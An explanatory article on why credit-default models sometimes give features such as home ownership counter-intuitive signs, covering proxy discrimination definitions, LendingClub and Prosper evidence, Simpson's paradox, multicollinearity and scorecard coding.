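# Counter-intuitive feature directions and proxy discrimination in credit-default models

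## How a credit-default model gives a feature a direction

A credit-default model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed. Lenders use the estimate to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. The model uses inputs called features, such as income, existing debt or home ownership, and each feature moves the estimate up or down. That direction, or sign, usually matches common sense. For example, past missed payments raise the predicted chance of default and a higher income lowers it. Sometimes the sign looks wrong, as when a model scores home owners as riskier than renters even though owning a home suggests savings and a steady income.

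Such a counter-intuitive sign can have several causes. Owners among the lender's customers may really default more often. Other features, such as income and payment history, may already account for whatever makes owners safe, so that the ownership feature reflects only the burden of a mortgage. The training data may be faulty, perhaps because someone swapped the codes for "own" and "rent". Or ownership may stand in for a protected group, such as a race or an age band, whose members default more often in the data. The sign alone does not distinguish between these causes, which call for very different responses. Swapped codes are a bug to fix, but using ownership as a stand-in for race may create a legal problem for the lender.

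### What goes in and what comes out

Developers train a default model on records of past borrowers. Each record contains the borrower's features and a label for whether the borrower later defaulted. Some features come from the loan application (income, job, whether the applicant owns or rents) and others from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders.

The label depends on how the modeler chooses to define default. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) built a model from the files of the US credit bureau Experian and counted a consumer as defaulting if any debt went 90 or more days past due within the next eight quarters. About 18 percent of the sample met this definition, and conventional US credit scores target the same outcome. Counting any debt matters for a feature like home ownership, because an owner with a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card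 has more debts to fall behind on than a renter with one card.

Albanesi and Vamossy trained their model on one quarter's data, using 79 features from the credit file, and tested it on data from eight quarters later. The model estimates each borrower's probability of default. A lender can set a cut-off on that probability or use it only to rank applicants, as a credit score does. Nobody has to specify a feature's direction in advance. The training procedure looks for the weights that best reproduce the labels, and the directions follow from those weights.

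### Reading the sign of a coefficient

Logistic regression, long a standard method for credit scoring, shows its directions openly. It adds up the features on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds of default = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bkxk

The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each x is a feature, each b is a coefficient that the training procedure estimates, and b0 is the log-odds when every feature is 0. If x1 equals 1 for owners and 0 for renters, the sign of b1 gives the direction of home ownership.

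Suppose b1 is 0.25. The odds ratio is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to that power, or 1.28, so an owner's odds of default are 1.28 times those of a renter whose other features are identical. A renter with a 10 percent chance of default has odds of 0.111. The matching owner has odds of 0.143, or a 12.5 percent chance. If the renter's chance is 40 percent, the matching owner's is about 46 percent. The same odds ratio therefore adds 2.5 percentage points in the first case and about 6 in the second. If b1 were −0.25, the odds ratio would be 0.78, and the owner matching the 10 percent renter would have an 8 percent chance of default.

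Many newer models have no single coefficient like b1 that gives a feature's direction. Gradient boosting, one of the most common methods, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. One tree might add 0.10 to the log-odds for homeowners whose debts exceed half their income and subtract 0.05 for all other homeowners. Another might split on ownership only among borrowers under 30, and many will not use ownership at all. As a result, owning a home can raise the model's prediction for one applicant and lower it for another.

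Albanesi and Vamossy's model combines gradient boosting with a neural network, so they needed separate interpretability techniques to learn which features drove its predictions. They found that the amounts a consumer owes explain 49 percent of the variation in the model's rankings. This figure measures importance, but not whether owing more raises or lowers the predicted risk of default. Analysts find the direction with tools such as SHAP values, which split one prediction among the features, and partial dependence, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes.

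### Three questions behind one sign

People can read the sign a model gives home ownership as the answer to at least three questions, and they tend to pick the one they had in mind.

The marginal direction of home ownership is whether owners default more or less than renters on average. Counting the defaults in each group shows this. If 8 percent of owners and 12 percent of renters default, ownership is associated with lower risk.

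The conditional direction of home ownership is whether owners default more or less than otherwise similar renters. Among people with the same income, debts and payment record, for example, 10 percent of owners and 9 percent of renters might default. This comparison and the unconditional one can both be correct in the same data. In a logistic model with several features, the sign of the coefficient b1 gives the conditional direction, which holds only relative to the other features in that model. Adding savings or dropping income may change the sign on ownership even though the borrowers are the same.

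Whether becoming an owner would change a person's risk is a causal question, and neither comparison settles it, because people who buy homes already differ from people who rent. Michael Carl Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) formally separates conditioning on a fact from intervening to bring it about. In lending, Pr[default | owner] is the default rate among people who own homes, while Pr[default | do(owner)] is the rate that would follow if someone made everyone an owner. The first rate also reflects whatever tends to accompany ownership, such as age, savings and family wealth, whereas intervening breaks the link between ownership and those factors.

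Changing an entry in an applicant's file is easy to confuse with changing the applicant's circumstances. An analyst can change "rent" to "own", leave every other entry alone and run the model again. Because the analyst sets all the inputs, conditioning and intervening give the same result here, as Tschantz points out, and the result is exact. But it only shows how the entry affects the model's prediction, not how owning a home affects a household.

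Editing one feature on an application can change the score more or less than a real change in the applicant's circumstances would, because the real change can also affect other features. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a hiring model for programmers with a large coefficient on years of programming experience and almost none on degree subject. Editing the subject on a finished application barely changes the score, but an applicant who had actually studied computer science would have started programming earlier, gained more experience and scored higher. Buying a home likewise changes a person's debts, monthly payments and cash in the bank, each of which may be a separate feature.

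A default model can predict well without any causal knowledge, using only the conditional relationship between its features and the label, provided that relationship continues to hold for new applicants. Applicants usually read a feature's direction causally. If told that owning a home counted against them, they take it to mean that the house made them a worse risk, or that selling it would help. They are often surprised because the marginal relationship is the reverse, with owners defaulting less on average. A feature's direction can therefore be correct for the lender's purpose even when it contradicts both the causal effect and the marginal relationship.

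### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, whose use in lending decisions the law restricts. Discrimination law has two main ways of describing wrongdoing by a lender.

Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Charging women more for the same loan is a plain case. A lender can also get there indirectly, by picking a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for the group, and US law still treats a criterion adopted for that reason as intentional disparate treatment, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, explains. Disparate impact concerns effects. A lender that refuses all renters applies one rule to everybody, and the rule may still shut out far more members of one racial group than of another. That is disparate impact if the lender has no sufficient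 justification for the rule. (Its status in US credit law is in dispute: a federal rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed it from the main credit-discrimination regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.)

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. In segregated neighbourhoods, for example, a postcode carries a lot of information about race. Being a proxy is by itself a fairly weak objection to using a feature, because almost everything in a credit file correlates at least slightly with age, sex or race. A proxy can also help predict default. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), observe that criteria relevant to a sound decision sometimes "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership".

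### Competing meanings of "proxy discrimination"

Almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but Tschantz argues that people disagree about what it is. He distinguishes "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending," which describes a correlation, from "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race," which describes how the model works. He calls the first element "capacity" (how accurately the feature can recreate the protected characteristic) and the second "use" (the feature helps determine the prediction). Others also require that the resulting decisions differ between groups, that the feature causes this difference, or that the feature helps determine the prediction *because* it tracks the group.

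Different selections from this list lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose home ownership correlates with race and raises predicted risk in a model, and the coefficient on home ownership stays the same when an analyst adds race. Three of the definitions in Tschantz's survey, from the writer Keith Kirkpatrick, the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, and the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, apply to this model as follows.

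| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick, "proxy" | The feature correlates with the protected characteristic | A proxy |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, "proxy discrimination" | The feature lies causally downstream of the characteristic, and changing the feature changes the prediction | Proxy discrimination, if race affects who owns a home |
| Prince and Schwarcz, "proxy discrimination" | The feature is useful to the decision-maker because of its link to the characteristic | Not proxy discrimination |

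These definitions differ in more than strictness. Tschantz describes an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so favours applicants willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. The causal definition of Kilbertus and colleagues therefore does not cover the case, even though the employer chose the criterion because it predicts healthcare costs.

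Definitions based on correlation, by contrast, are too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a substitute for race. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a logical definition that is even broader in one respect. Under this definition, a feature is a proxy if, in some context fixed by other facts about a person, its value lets one infer the protected characteristic. A feature with no overall correlation with that characteristic could therefore qualify.

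Tschantz concludes that no combination of conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and that the term covers a cluster of related worries. One definition is much more useful than the others for explaining a feature's sign, because it concerns where the feature's weight comes from. From here on, proxy discrimination means treating people differently through a proxy whose weight in the model comes at least partly from its link to a protected characteristic. This definition follows Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020).

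Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the variants in their families. If the model included genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Membership would still predict claims as well as before if the model included race instead, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy. Under this definition, the pricing is therefore not proxy discrimination by race, though it may well have a disparate impact on African Americans.

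By the same reasoning, if adding race to the model lowers the owner's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.05, most of the apparent risk of owning a home came from racial differences in default rates. If the coefficient stays at 0.25, race doesn't explain it. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used the closely related idea of a "differential effect," which a feature has when its weight differs from the weight it would get in a demographically neutral model.

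A lender whose software only searches for accurate predictions can discriminate by proxy without knowing or intending it. Prince and Schwarcz class this unintentional form as a kind of disparate impact. They count redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, as intentional proxy discrimination.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that this type of definition ties a feature's status to one prediction task, so the same feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of something else. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, prefers to measure how strongly a feature's values reveal group membership, whatever the model predicts. That preference is reasonable for a lender screening hundreds of features before building any model. However, this measure cannot explain why a feature's weight is positive or negative,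 because a feature may reveal a great deal about race and still get its weight entirely from something else.

Tschantz raises a more awkward problem with training methods that divide the weight between two features when they predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can give each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when both are present and give either one a coefficient of 1 when it is alone. An auditor will then conclude that whichever feature they start with is a proxy for the other. They can tell which one is the proxy only if they know how the two features arise in the world.

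## What loan data show about home ownership and default

In the largest public records of US consumer loans, home owners usually default less than renters, both on average and among borrowers who are alike in many other respects. A model that scores owners as riskier therefore departs from the common pattern. During the housing slump that began in 2007, however, owners in states with falling house prices fell behind on payments sooner than similar borrowers who did not own homes.

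The records come from LendingClub and Prosper, two US websites that started as peer-to-peer marketplaces, where individuals funded other people's loans. Both published the details and outcomes of their loans, which are unsecured. The lender has no claim on the borrower's house, so an owner can default on the loan while still paying the mortgage. The records show outcomes only for applicants who got a loan, and this selection can distort a feature's direction.

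### Default rates by housing situation

Serrano-Cinca, Gutiérrez-Nieto and López-Palacios (2015), in *Determinants of Default in P2P Lending*, studied 24,449 three-year LendingClub loans made from 2008 to 2011. Borrowers defaulted on 10.9 percent of them. The rate was 9.9 percent for borrowers with a mortgage, 10.8 percent for those who owned their homes outright and 11.7 percent for renters.

These are marginal comparisons, with no other feature held fixed. The gap of 1.8 percentage points between renters and mortgage holders is unlikely to be due to chance, since each group has more than 10,000 borrowers. There are only 1,940 outright owners, so their default rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. They could plausibly be as safe as mortgage holders or as risky as renters.

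Serrano-Cinca and colleagues ran a separate Cox regression for each feature, relating it to the time until default, and found the same ranking. At any given time, renters' risk of default was 1.175 times that of all other borrowers, and mortgage holders' risk was 0.838 times that of all others. Outright owners' risk was 0.993 times that of all others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

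One set of results appears to show the opposite, that owners are riskier than renters. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues also fitted logistic models to 274 loans from early 2008, half of them defaults. In the model that adds borrower characteristics to LendingClub's risk grade, renters were the most likely to repay, followed by mortgage holders and then outright owners. But none of the housing coefficients is statistically significant, and all are close to −20, which is implausibly large in magnitude on the log-odds scale. Such values usually mean that the reference group was too small, or its outcomes too uniform, to estimate a coefficient. These results are therefore not evidence that owners are riskier.

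### Comparing similar borrowers

In *Important Factors Determining Fintech Loan Default*, Croux, Jagtiani and colleagues (2020) used a much larger LendingClub sample of about 1.35 million loans made from 2007 to 2018. They counted a loan as defaulted if LendingClub charged it off (wrote it off as a loss), which happened to 20 percent of the loans.

Their first logistic model has 99 features and covers the 1.06 million loans with complete records. The features include income, debts, past delinquencies, occupation, local economic conditions, and the grade and interest rate that LendingClub assigned. Two indicators describe housing, one for having a mortgage and one for renting. Outright owners and a few borrowers in minor categories have no indicator, so they are the baseline for the other two groups.

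Croux and colleagues then used the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and so drops features that add little to the prediction. They fitted a second logistic model to the 58 features it kept, which included both housing indicators.

| Housing situation | Default rate, 2008–2011 loans (Serrano-Cinca and colleagues) | Coefficient with 99 features (Croux and colleagues) | Coefficient with 58 features (Croux and colleagues) |
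|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 9.9% | −0.112 | −0.153 |
| Owned outright | 10.8% | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| Rented | 11.7% | +0.158 | +0.173 |

The ranking of the ownership groups by default risk is therefore the same with and without controls for the other features. In the first model, renters' log-odds of default are 0.27 higher than mortgage holders', an odds ratio of 1.31. If a mortgage holder has a 20 percent probability of default, an otherwise identical outright owner has a probability of about 22 percent and an otherwise identical renter about 25 percent. The standard errors are about 0.009, so none of these differences is plausibly due to chance.

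The ranking also holds after a correction for unfinished loans. A five-year loan from 2016 could appear in the sample only if the borrower had already defaulted or repaid early, which may exaggerate default among recent loans. Croux and colleagues repeated the analysis on 651,555 loans old enough to have reached the end of their term. The coefficients were −0.136 for a mortgage and +0.125 for renting.

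The housing coefficients are best read as approximate, because an indicator for late fees may have absorbed some of the difference between owners and renters. This indicator has the largest coefficient in the first model, 1.81. Croux and colleagues treat it as a sign of how the applicant behaved before the loan, but their appendix defines it as late fees received to date, which suggests fees on the loan itself. If so, it partly records the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

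"Owner" can also be defined in different ways. Croux and colleagues write that about 50 percent of LendingClub's borrowers owned a home, but their table shows that this figure counts only those with a mortgage. Another 40 percent rented, and most of the remaining 10 percent owned outright, so the ownership rate was closer to 60 percent. Coding "owner" as "has a mortgage" could therefore give a different coefficient than coding it as "does not rent," even on the same loans.

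### Why mortgage holders default less than outright owners

In the LendingClub data, people with a mortgage are safer borrowers than people who own their homes outright. This may seem odd, since mortgage payments take a large share of many households' income. The debt-to-income ratio excludes those payments and the model has little else that reflects them, so the mortgage indicator should capture most of any extra risk they create, yet that indicator is negative.

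A plausible reason is that mortgage lenders screen borrowers. Before granting a mortgage, a lender typically checks the applicant's income, savings, debts and payment record, and asks for a down payment. A borrower who still has a mortgage has passed that check and, in most cases, kept up the payments. An outright owner may have passed a similar check decades ago, or may never have faced one because they inherited the house or bought a cheap one with cash.

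Part of this screening is visible in LendingClub's grades. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues found that borrowers with mortgages tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.118) and renters worse ones (−0.124), while outright ownership had almost no correlation with the grade (0.018). According to Croux and colleagues, LendingClub's credit models did not use home ownership directly, so mortgage holders probably got better grades because of other information in their credit files.

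The grade cannot explain the gap that remains when the model holds the grade fixed. Either the mortgage lender must have known something that LendingClub did not, or the mortgage must reflect some other strength. The first explanation is plausible because mortgage lenders commonly ask for tax returns and bank statements, whereas LendingClub borrowers reported their own incomes, and the company left 28 percent of those incomes unverified.

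Income verification also had a counter-intuitive sign. Borrowers whose income LendingClub did not verify defaulted less than similar borrowers whose income it did verify, with a coefficient of −0.144. LendingClub probably checked the applicants it had doubts about, so the feature reflects those doubts rather than an effect of the check itself.

Outright owners who apply to LendingClub may also be riskier than outright owners in general. Owners can often borrow against their homes at less than LendingClub's average rate of 13 percent. Outright owners have the most to borrow against, so those who take an expensive unsecured loan instead may have been refused elsewhere, perhaps because their income is unsteady. If so, the coefficient describes the outright owners who apply to LendingClub and would not carry over to a bank whose customers include outright owners of every sort. The two LendingClub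 studies cannot separate this explanation from screening by mortgage lenders.

### Reasons for each direction

Owners can be safer borrowers than renters for several reasons. An owner who loses a job or falls ill can borrow against the house or sell it. Owners also tend to move less often, and people who stay at one address often have stable jobs. Owners who expect to refinance or buy again have more to lose from a damaged credit record. Many have also passed a mortgage lender's checks.

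Other mechanisms work in the opposite direction:

- Mortgage payments, property tax and repairs compete with the instalments on a personal loan. A household that cannot pay everything may put the mortgage first to avoid losing its home.
- Housing wealth is illiquid. An owner with $200,000 in a house and $500 in the bank can miss an instalment as easily as a renter with $500 in the bank.
- When prices fall, that wealth shrinks and may disappear, and with it the option of selling or refinancing to get out of trouble.
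- Some US states protect a home in bankruptcy. In Florida, for instance, a bankrupt owner may be able to shed unsecured debts and keep the house, which makes default less costly.

Serrano-Cinca and colleagues suggest that renting might count against a retired applicant but be irrelevant for a recently married young couple. A logistic model with a single ownership coefficient would give renting the same weight in both cases.

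### Owners in the housing slump

Prosper's early loans are a useful test because they cover both the peak of the US housing boom and the start of the slump. *Learning by Doing with Asymmetric Information* (Freedman and Jin, 2011) describes how the site worked from June 2006 to July 2008. Borrowers asked for between $1,000 and $25,000 over three years and named the highest interest rate they would accept. Lenders saw each applicant's credit grade, debt-to-income ratio and home ownership status, then bid against one another. Prosper recorded home ownership only as yes or no, so its data do not separate outright owners from mortgage holders.

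Ownership on its own had no significant relationship with how soon a Prosper loan went bad, once credit grade, loan size and debt relative to income were held fixed. The relationship depended on house prices in the borrower's state. Across about 14,500 loans, the estimated difference between owners and other borrowers was:

difference in log time until the loan worsens = 0.012 + 9.0 × quarterly change in log house prices

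A loan worsened when it went from current to late, or from late to default. A positive difference means that owners' loans took longer to worsen than those of similar non-owners. If prices were flat in the previous quarter, the difference is 0.012, which is well within the margin of error. If prices fell by 2 percent, it is about −0.17, so owners' loans worsened after roughly 15 percent less time. If prices rose by 2 percent, owners' loans took about 21 percent longer to worsen.

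This is the best evidence in these datasets for a real reversal, but it covers about two years of lending on a small, new website. It also uses statewide prices, which can hide large differences between cities. States with falling prices may have had other problems too, although the estimate hardly changed when the model included state income and unemployment.

A model that includes home ownership but leaves out house prices learns one average relationship between ownership and default. The sign of that relationship depends on the mix of training loans from rising and falling housing markets, so two lenders could apply the same method correctly in different states or years and get opposite signs.

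Prosper's lenders charged homeowners about half a percentage point more interest, at the median rate, than non-owners with the same credit grade and similar debts, even where house prices were flat. The premium was larger where prices were falling and in states that protect valuable homes in bankruptcy. It arose partly because owners offered to pay higher rates. A model trained to predict Prosper's interest rates would therefore have given ownership an unfavourable sign, even though ownership alone did not predict late payment.

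Freedman and Jin found that early Prosper lenders underestimated how often borrowers would default, even after allowing for the financial crisis. Lenders whose loans went bad became more cautious, and the site gradually excluded more borrowers with poor credit. The homeowners who got loans in 2008 therefore differed from those who got them in 2006, which is another reason the direction of the link between home ownership and default could change over time.

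The most recent of these loans date from 2018, before the pandemic and the steep rise in US mortgage rates in 2022. An owner who fixed a low rate in 2021 may pay much less for housing than a renter whose rent has risen since, while someone who bought at the higher rates may be under more financial strain. A lender in 2026 would need to check the direction of the relationship between home ownership and default on its own recent loans.

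### Why home ownership is a sensitive feature

In 2022, the US home ownership rate was about 30 percentage points lower among Black households than among white ones. A model that rewards ownership therefore gives white applicants an advantage on average, even if its developers never see anyone's race.

The LendingClub coefficients give a rough estimate of this effect, if the ownership gap among a lender's applicants matches the national one and every owner has a mortgage. Multiplying the 0.27 difference between renters and mortgage holders by the ownership gap of 0.30 gives an increase of about 0.08 in the average log-odds of default for Black applicants relative to white applicants. For an applicant with a 20 percent chance of default, that increase adds about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate covers only the housing feature and excludes any differences in income, debts or credit history.

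If a model scores homeowners as riskier, the average effect reverses and disadvantages groups that are more likely to own homes, such as white and older applicants. Home ownership carries the same information about race whether the model scores owners as riskier or safer.

Croux and colleagues warn that home ownership may be correlated with race, age and other characteristics that US law bars lenders from using. They say this is why lenders do not commonly use home ownership in credit decisions. In their view, a lender may consider it when judging ability to pay, but must show that doing so does not disadvantage protected groups. They wrote in 2020, before the federal credit-discrimination rule changed in July 2026.

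Neither LendingClub study includes the borrower's race, so neither can show whether ownership predicts default partly because it is correlated with race. Ownership still predicts default after adjustment for dozens of financial features, which could reflect a real difference in savings or stability, or a racial difference in default rates that the other features do not capture.

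## How other features in the model reverse a sign

Adding one feature to a model can reverse the direction of another, even when every record is correct. In LendingClub data, renters were riskier than mortgage holders with and without controls, so the direction of home ownership did not reverse. A reversal does occur in a hypothetical example where a lender sorts 2,000 past borrowers into two income bands.

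| Defaults | Owners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 48 of 800 (6%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Low income | 50 of 200 (25%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All borrowers | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) | 169 of 1,000 (16.9%) |

Owners default less than renters overall but more than renters within each income band, because 80% of owners have high incomes, compared with 20% of renters, and income matters much more than ownership. The owners' overall rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 25% = 9.8%, and the renters' is 0.2 × 4.5% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.9%. If renters had the owners' mix of incomes but kept their own default rate in each band, their overall rate would be 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.6%, which is lower than the owners'.

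A logistic regression with ownership as its only feature gives owners a coefficient of −0.63, an odds ratio of 0.53. With an indicator for low income added, the coefficient becomes +0.29, an odds ratio of 1.34. The first is the marginal direction and the second the conditional one, and both are correct. A lender that knows only an applicant's housing situation should treat owners as safer. If it also knows the applicant's income, it should treat an owner as somewhat riskier than a renter in the same band. (Which of these directions a SHAP value reflects depends on how the method handles the link between ownership and income.)

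Owners get better scores than renters on average, despite the positive coefficient. Ordinary logistic regression reproduces the average default rate of any group that has its own indicator, so the model with income still predicts an average default rate of 9.8 percent for owners and 16.9 percent for renters.

### Simpson's paradox and suppression

In this pattern, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give a medical example. Overall, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded less often than a less invasive operation (78 against 83 percent), but it succeeded more often for both large stones (73 against 69 percent) and small ones (93 against 87 percent). Surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones,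 which are harder to treat.

In regression, the corresponding phenomenon is negative suppression, in which a feature's coefficient changes sign once a correlated feature enters the model. For a linear regression with two features, Nickerson and Brown give the coefficient of the first as:

β1 = (r_y1 − r_y2 × r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

Here r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the two features with the outcome, r_12 is their correlation with each other, and all variables are standardized. In the example, the correlation with default is 0.104 for renting and 0.225 for low income, and the correlation between the two features is 0.60. The numerator is 0.104 − 0.225 × 0.60 = −0.031, so renting lowers the predicted risk once income is in the model. The sign reverses whenever r_12 exceeds r_y1 / r_y2, which is 0.46 here. Even a moderate correlation with a stronger feature is therefore enough to reverse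 the sign of a feature that predicts default only weakly.

Nickerson and Brown go slightly too far in treating Simpson's paradox and negative suppression as equivalent for tables like this one. *Odds are the sign is right* (2023) proves that the paradox implies a reversed coefficient in linear regression, but a coefficient can also reverse without the paradox. If only 32 of the 800 high-income owners had defaulted, their 4 percent default rate would be lower than that of high-income renters. The ownership coefficient in the model with income would still be positive, at about 0.2, because low-income owners would outweigh high-income owners, so it would have the wrong sign for most owners.

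In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, Arah (2008) argues that statistical criteria cannot determine whether to hold another feature fixed when the question is causal. If high income helps people buy homes and avoid default, holding income fixed removes a distortion from the estimated effect of ownership on default. But buying a home changes a household's monthly housing payment, so holding that payment fixed hides part of the effect of ownership.

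Developers also have some control over the sign through the features they choose. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) describes the geometry of these reversals and proves that a non-negligible set of perturbations can reverse selected coefficients in a regression with several features. A developer who keeps adding features until ownership has the expected sign therefore learns little about ownership.

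### Near-duplicate features and unstable signs

The reversal in the invented example comes from a real difference within the income bands, so it would persist in a larger sample. Other reversals appear in some samples but not others, and are common when two features are nearly duplicates, such as a card's balance on the statement date and at the end of the month.

Suppose two balances rise and fall together, and each has a true coefficient of 0.5. The data show clearly that the coefficients add up to about 1, but only the few borrowers whose balances differ provide information about how to divide that total. A small sample might give coefficients of 2.3 and −1.3, and most predictions would hardly change.

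Statisticians call such overlap multicollinearity and often measure it with the variance inflation factor (VIF):

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of one feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. A VIF of 4 means the variance of the feature's coefficient is four times what it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others, so its standard error is twice as large. Many analysts treat a VIF above 10 as a serious problem. *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) warns against this habit.

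A high VIF can also be an artefact of using a small group as the baseline for a categorical feature. The training company Statistical Horizons points out that if 45 percent of people are married, 45 percent have never married and the remaining 10 percent are the baseline, both indicators have a VIF of at least 3. The same is true of the housing indicators in the LendingClub data, where the baseline group was just as small. Choosing a larger group as the baseline would lower the VIF without changing any prediction.

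### A test of VIF thresholds at a South African bank

Standard Bank in South Africa used to exclude features with a VIF above 2.5 from its credit models, a deliberately conservative limit. *The impact of pre-selected variance inflation factor thresholds* (de Jongh, de Jongh and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the bank could relax the limit.

They began with simulated borrowers described by five features. The fourth was the sum of the second and third plus a little noise, and the fifth was nearly a copy of the fourth, with a correlation of 0.995. All five had a true coefficient of 1. In 100 simulated samples of 250 borrowers, the fourth feature's estimated coefficient averaged 0.95, but its standard deviation was 2.8. If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of them had the wrong sign. With 1,000 borrowers, the share would be about a fifth.

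These errors barely affected accuracy. In new samples of 250 borrowers, the model with all five features ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for a model with only the first three features.

The researchers then used 335,523 of the bank's accounts, about 3 percent of which defaulted, and 73 candidate features. They built one model for each of four VIF thresholds. They measured accuracy with the Gini statistic, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

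| Highest VIF allowed | Features in the model | Highest VIF in the model | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38 | 11.85 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 34 | 9.72 | 0.828 |
| 5 | 29 | 4.25 | 0.827 |
| 2.5 | 21 | 2.39 | 0.814 |

The strictest threshold therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, while the other three performed almost equally well. To test stability, de Jongh and colleagues refitted each model on random samples of 0.5 to 90 percent of the accounts. The standard errors were similar for all four thresholds. They were small in large samples and rose sharply once a sample had fewer than about 13,000 accounts, or 400 defaults.

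The researchers used a second dataset, of 225,920 accounts from 2008, to follow the models over time. The model with the 2.5 threshold had a Gini of 0.781, compared with 0.799 and 0.803 for thresholds of 5 and 10, and it continued to rank borrowers less accurately than the other two through August 2011. Standard Bank accepted the recommendation to relax its limit.

The study is good evidence about accuracy but weaker evidence about signs. It did not report how often signs reversed in the bank's data. No feature in the bank's models had a VIF above 12, whereas the near-duplicates in the simulation had VIFs above 200. A standard error of 0.1 is small by the study's measure, but it still leaves the sign of a 0.05 coefficient in doubt.

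A low VIF does not guarantee a meaningful sign either. In the 2,000-borrower example, ownership has a VIF of only 1.56, which would pass every threshold in the study. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, show that leaving out a relevant feature can distort the remaining coefficients while lowering their VIFs.

A larger sample does not remove this distortion. Kalnins (2018) shows in *Multicollinearity* that when an unobserved factor affects two correlated features, their coefficients can be large, statistically significant and misleadingly opposite in sign. In credit data, that factor might be family wealth, which affects both home ownership and savings.

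### Weight-of-evidence coding

Many lenders make reversals easier to notice through the way they code features. A traditional scorecard, which *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes as still widely deployed, sorts each feature into groups and replaces each group with its weight of evidence (WOE):

WOE = ln(share of all repaying borrowers in the group / share of all defaulters in the group)

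Among the 2,000 borrowers, owners make up 52.0 percent of those who repaid and 36.7 percent of those who defaulted. Their WOE is ln(0.520 / 0.367) = +0.35, and the renters' is −0.28. A positive value always marks a group that is safer than average, whether the feature is housing, income or age. In a model that predicts repayment, every coefficient should therefore be positive. (In a model that predicts default, every coefficient should be negative.)

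*Weight of Evidence, Dummy Variables, and Degrees Of Freedom* (Lund, 2021) shows that a WOE feature always gets a coefficient of exactly 1 when it is the only feature in a model that predicts repayment. In the example, adding income changes the ownership coefficient from 1 to about −0.46, while income gets about 1.12. The minus sign is easy to spot among positive coefficients, whereas with ordinary coding a reader would have to remember which direction to expect from each feature.

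A SAS forum user, nismail1976, described such a case in a scorecard for credit card applications. As expected, the WOE values showed risk rising with the share of available credit that applicants had already used, but the coefficient had the wrong sign.

Some developers require the common sign. *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) says the coefficients should be non-negative for interpretability and robustness, and notes that multicollinearity can prevent this. Requiring non-negative coefficients amounts to assuming that every feature keeps its marginal direction when the model holds the other features fixed. That assumption is false for the 2,000 borrowers, so the rule would reject a correct coefficient.

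WOE coding can also hide a reversal. A housing feature with three groups (mortgage, outright ownership and renting) gets a single coefficient, which can widen or narrow all the gaps between the groups or reverse their whole order. If outright owners alone became riskier than renters after adjustment for income, the coefficient could not show it.

### Dropping the offending feature

Modelers often respond to an unexpected sign by removing a feature. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) recommends keeping only one of two highly correlated variables in a scorecard. Whether dropping the other is harmless depends on how much the two overlap.

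Removing near-duplicate features usually has little effect on a model's accuracy. In the simulation by de Jongh and colleagues, removing the fourth and fifth features raised the coefficients of the second and third from about 1 to about 3, with almost no loss of accuracy, because the remaining features took over the weight of the missing ones. This can also happen when the missing feature is a protected characteristic. *Class(ic) Scorecards* (Scallan, 2011) describes "families" of features in bank data, such as several measures of how long an account has been over its limit. Once one member of a family is in the model, the others add little. The choice between them is arbitrary, so a lender can pick the one that is easiest to explain.

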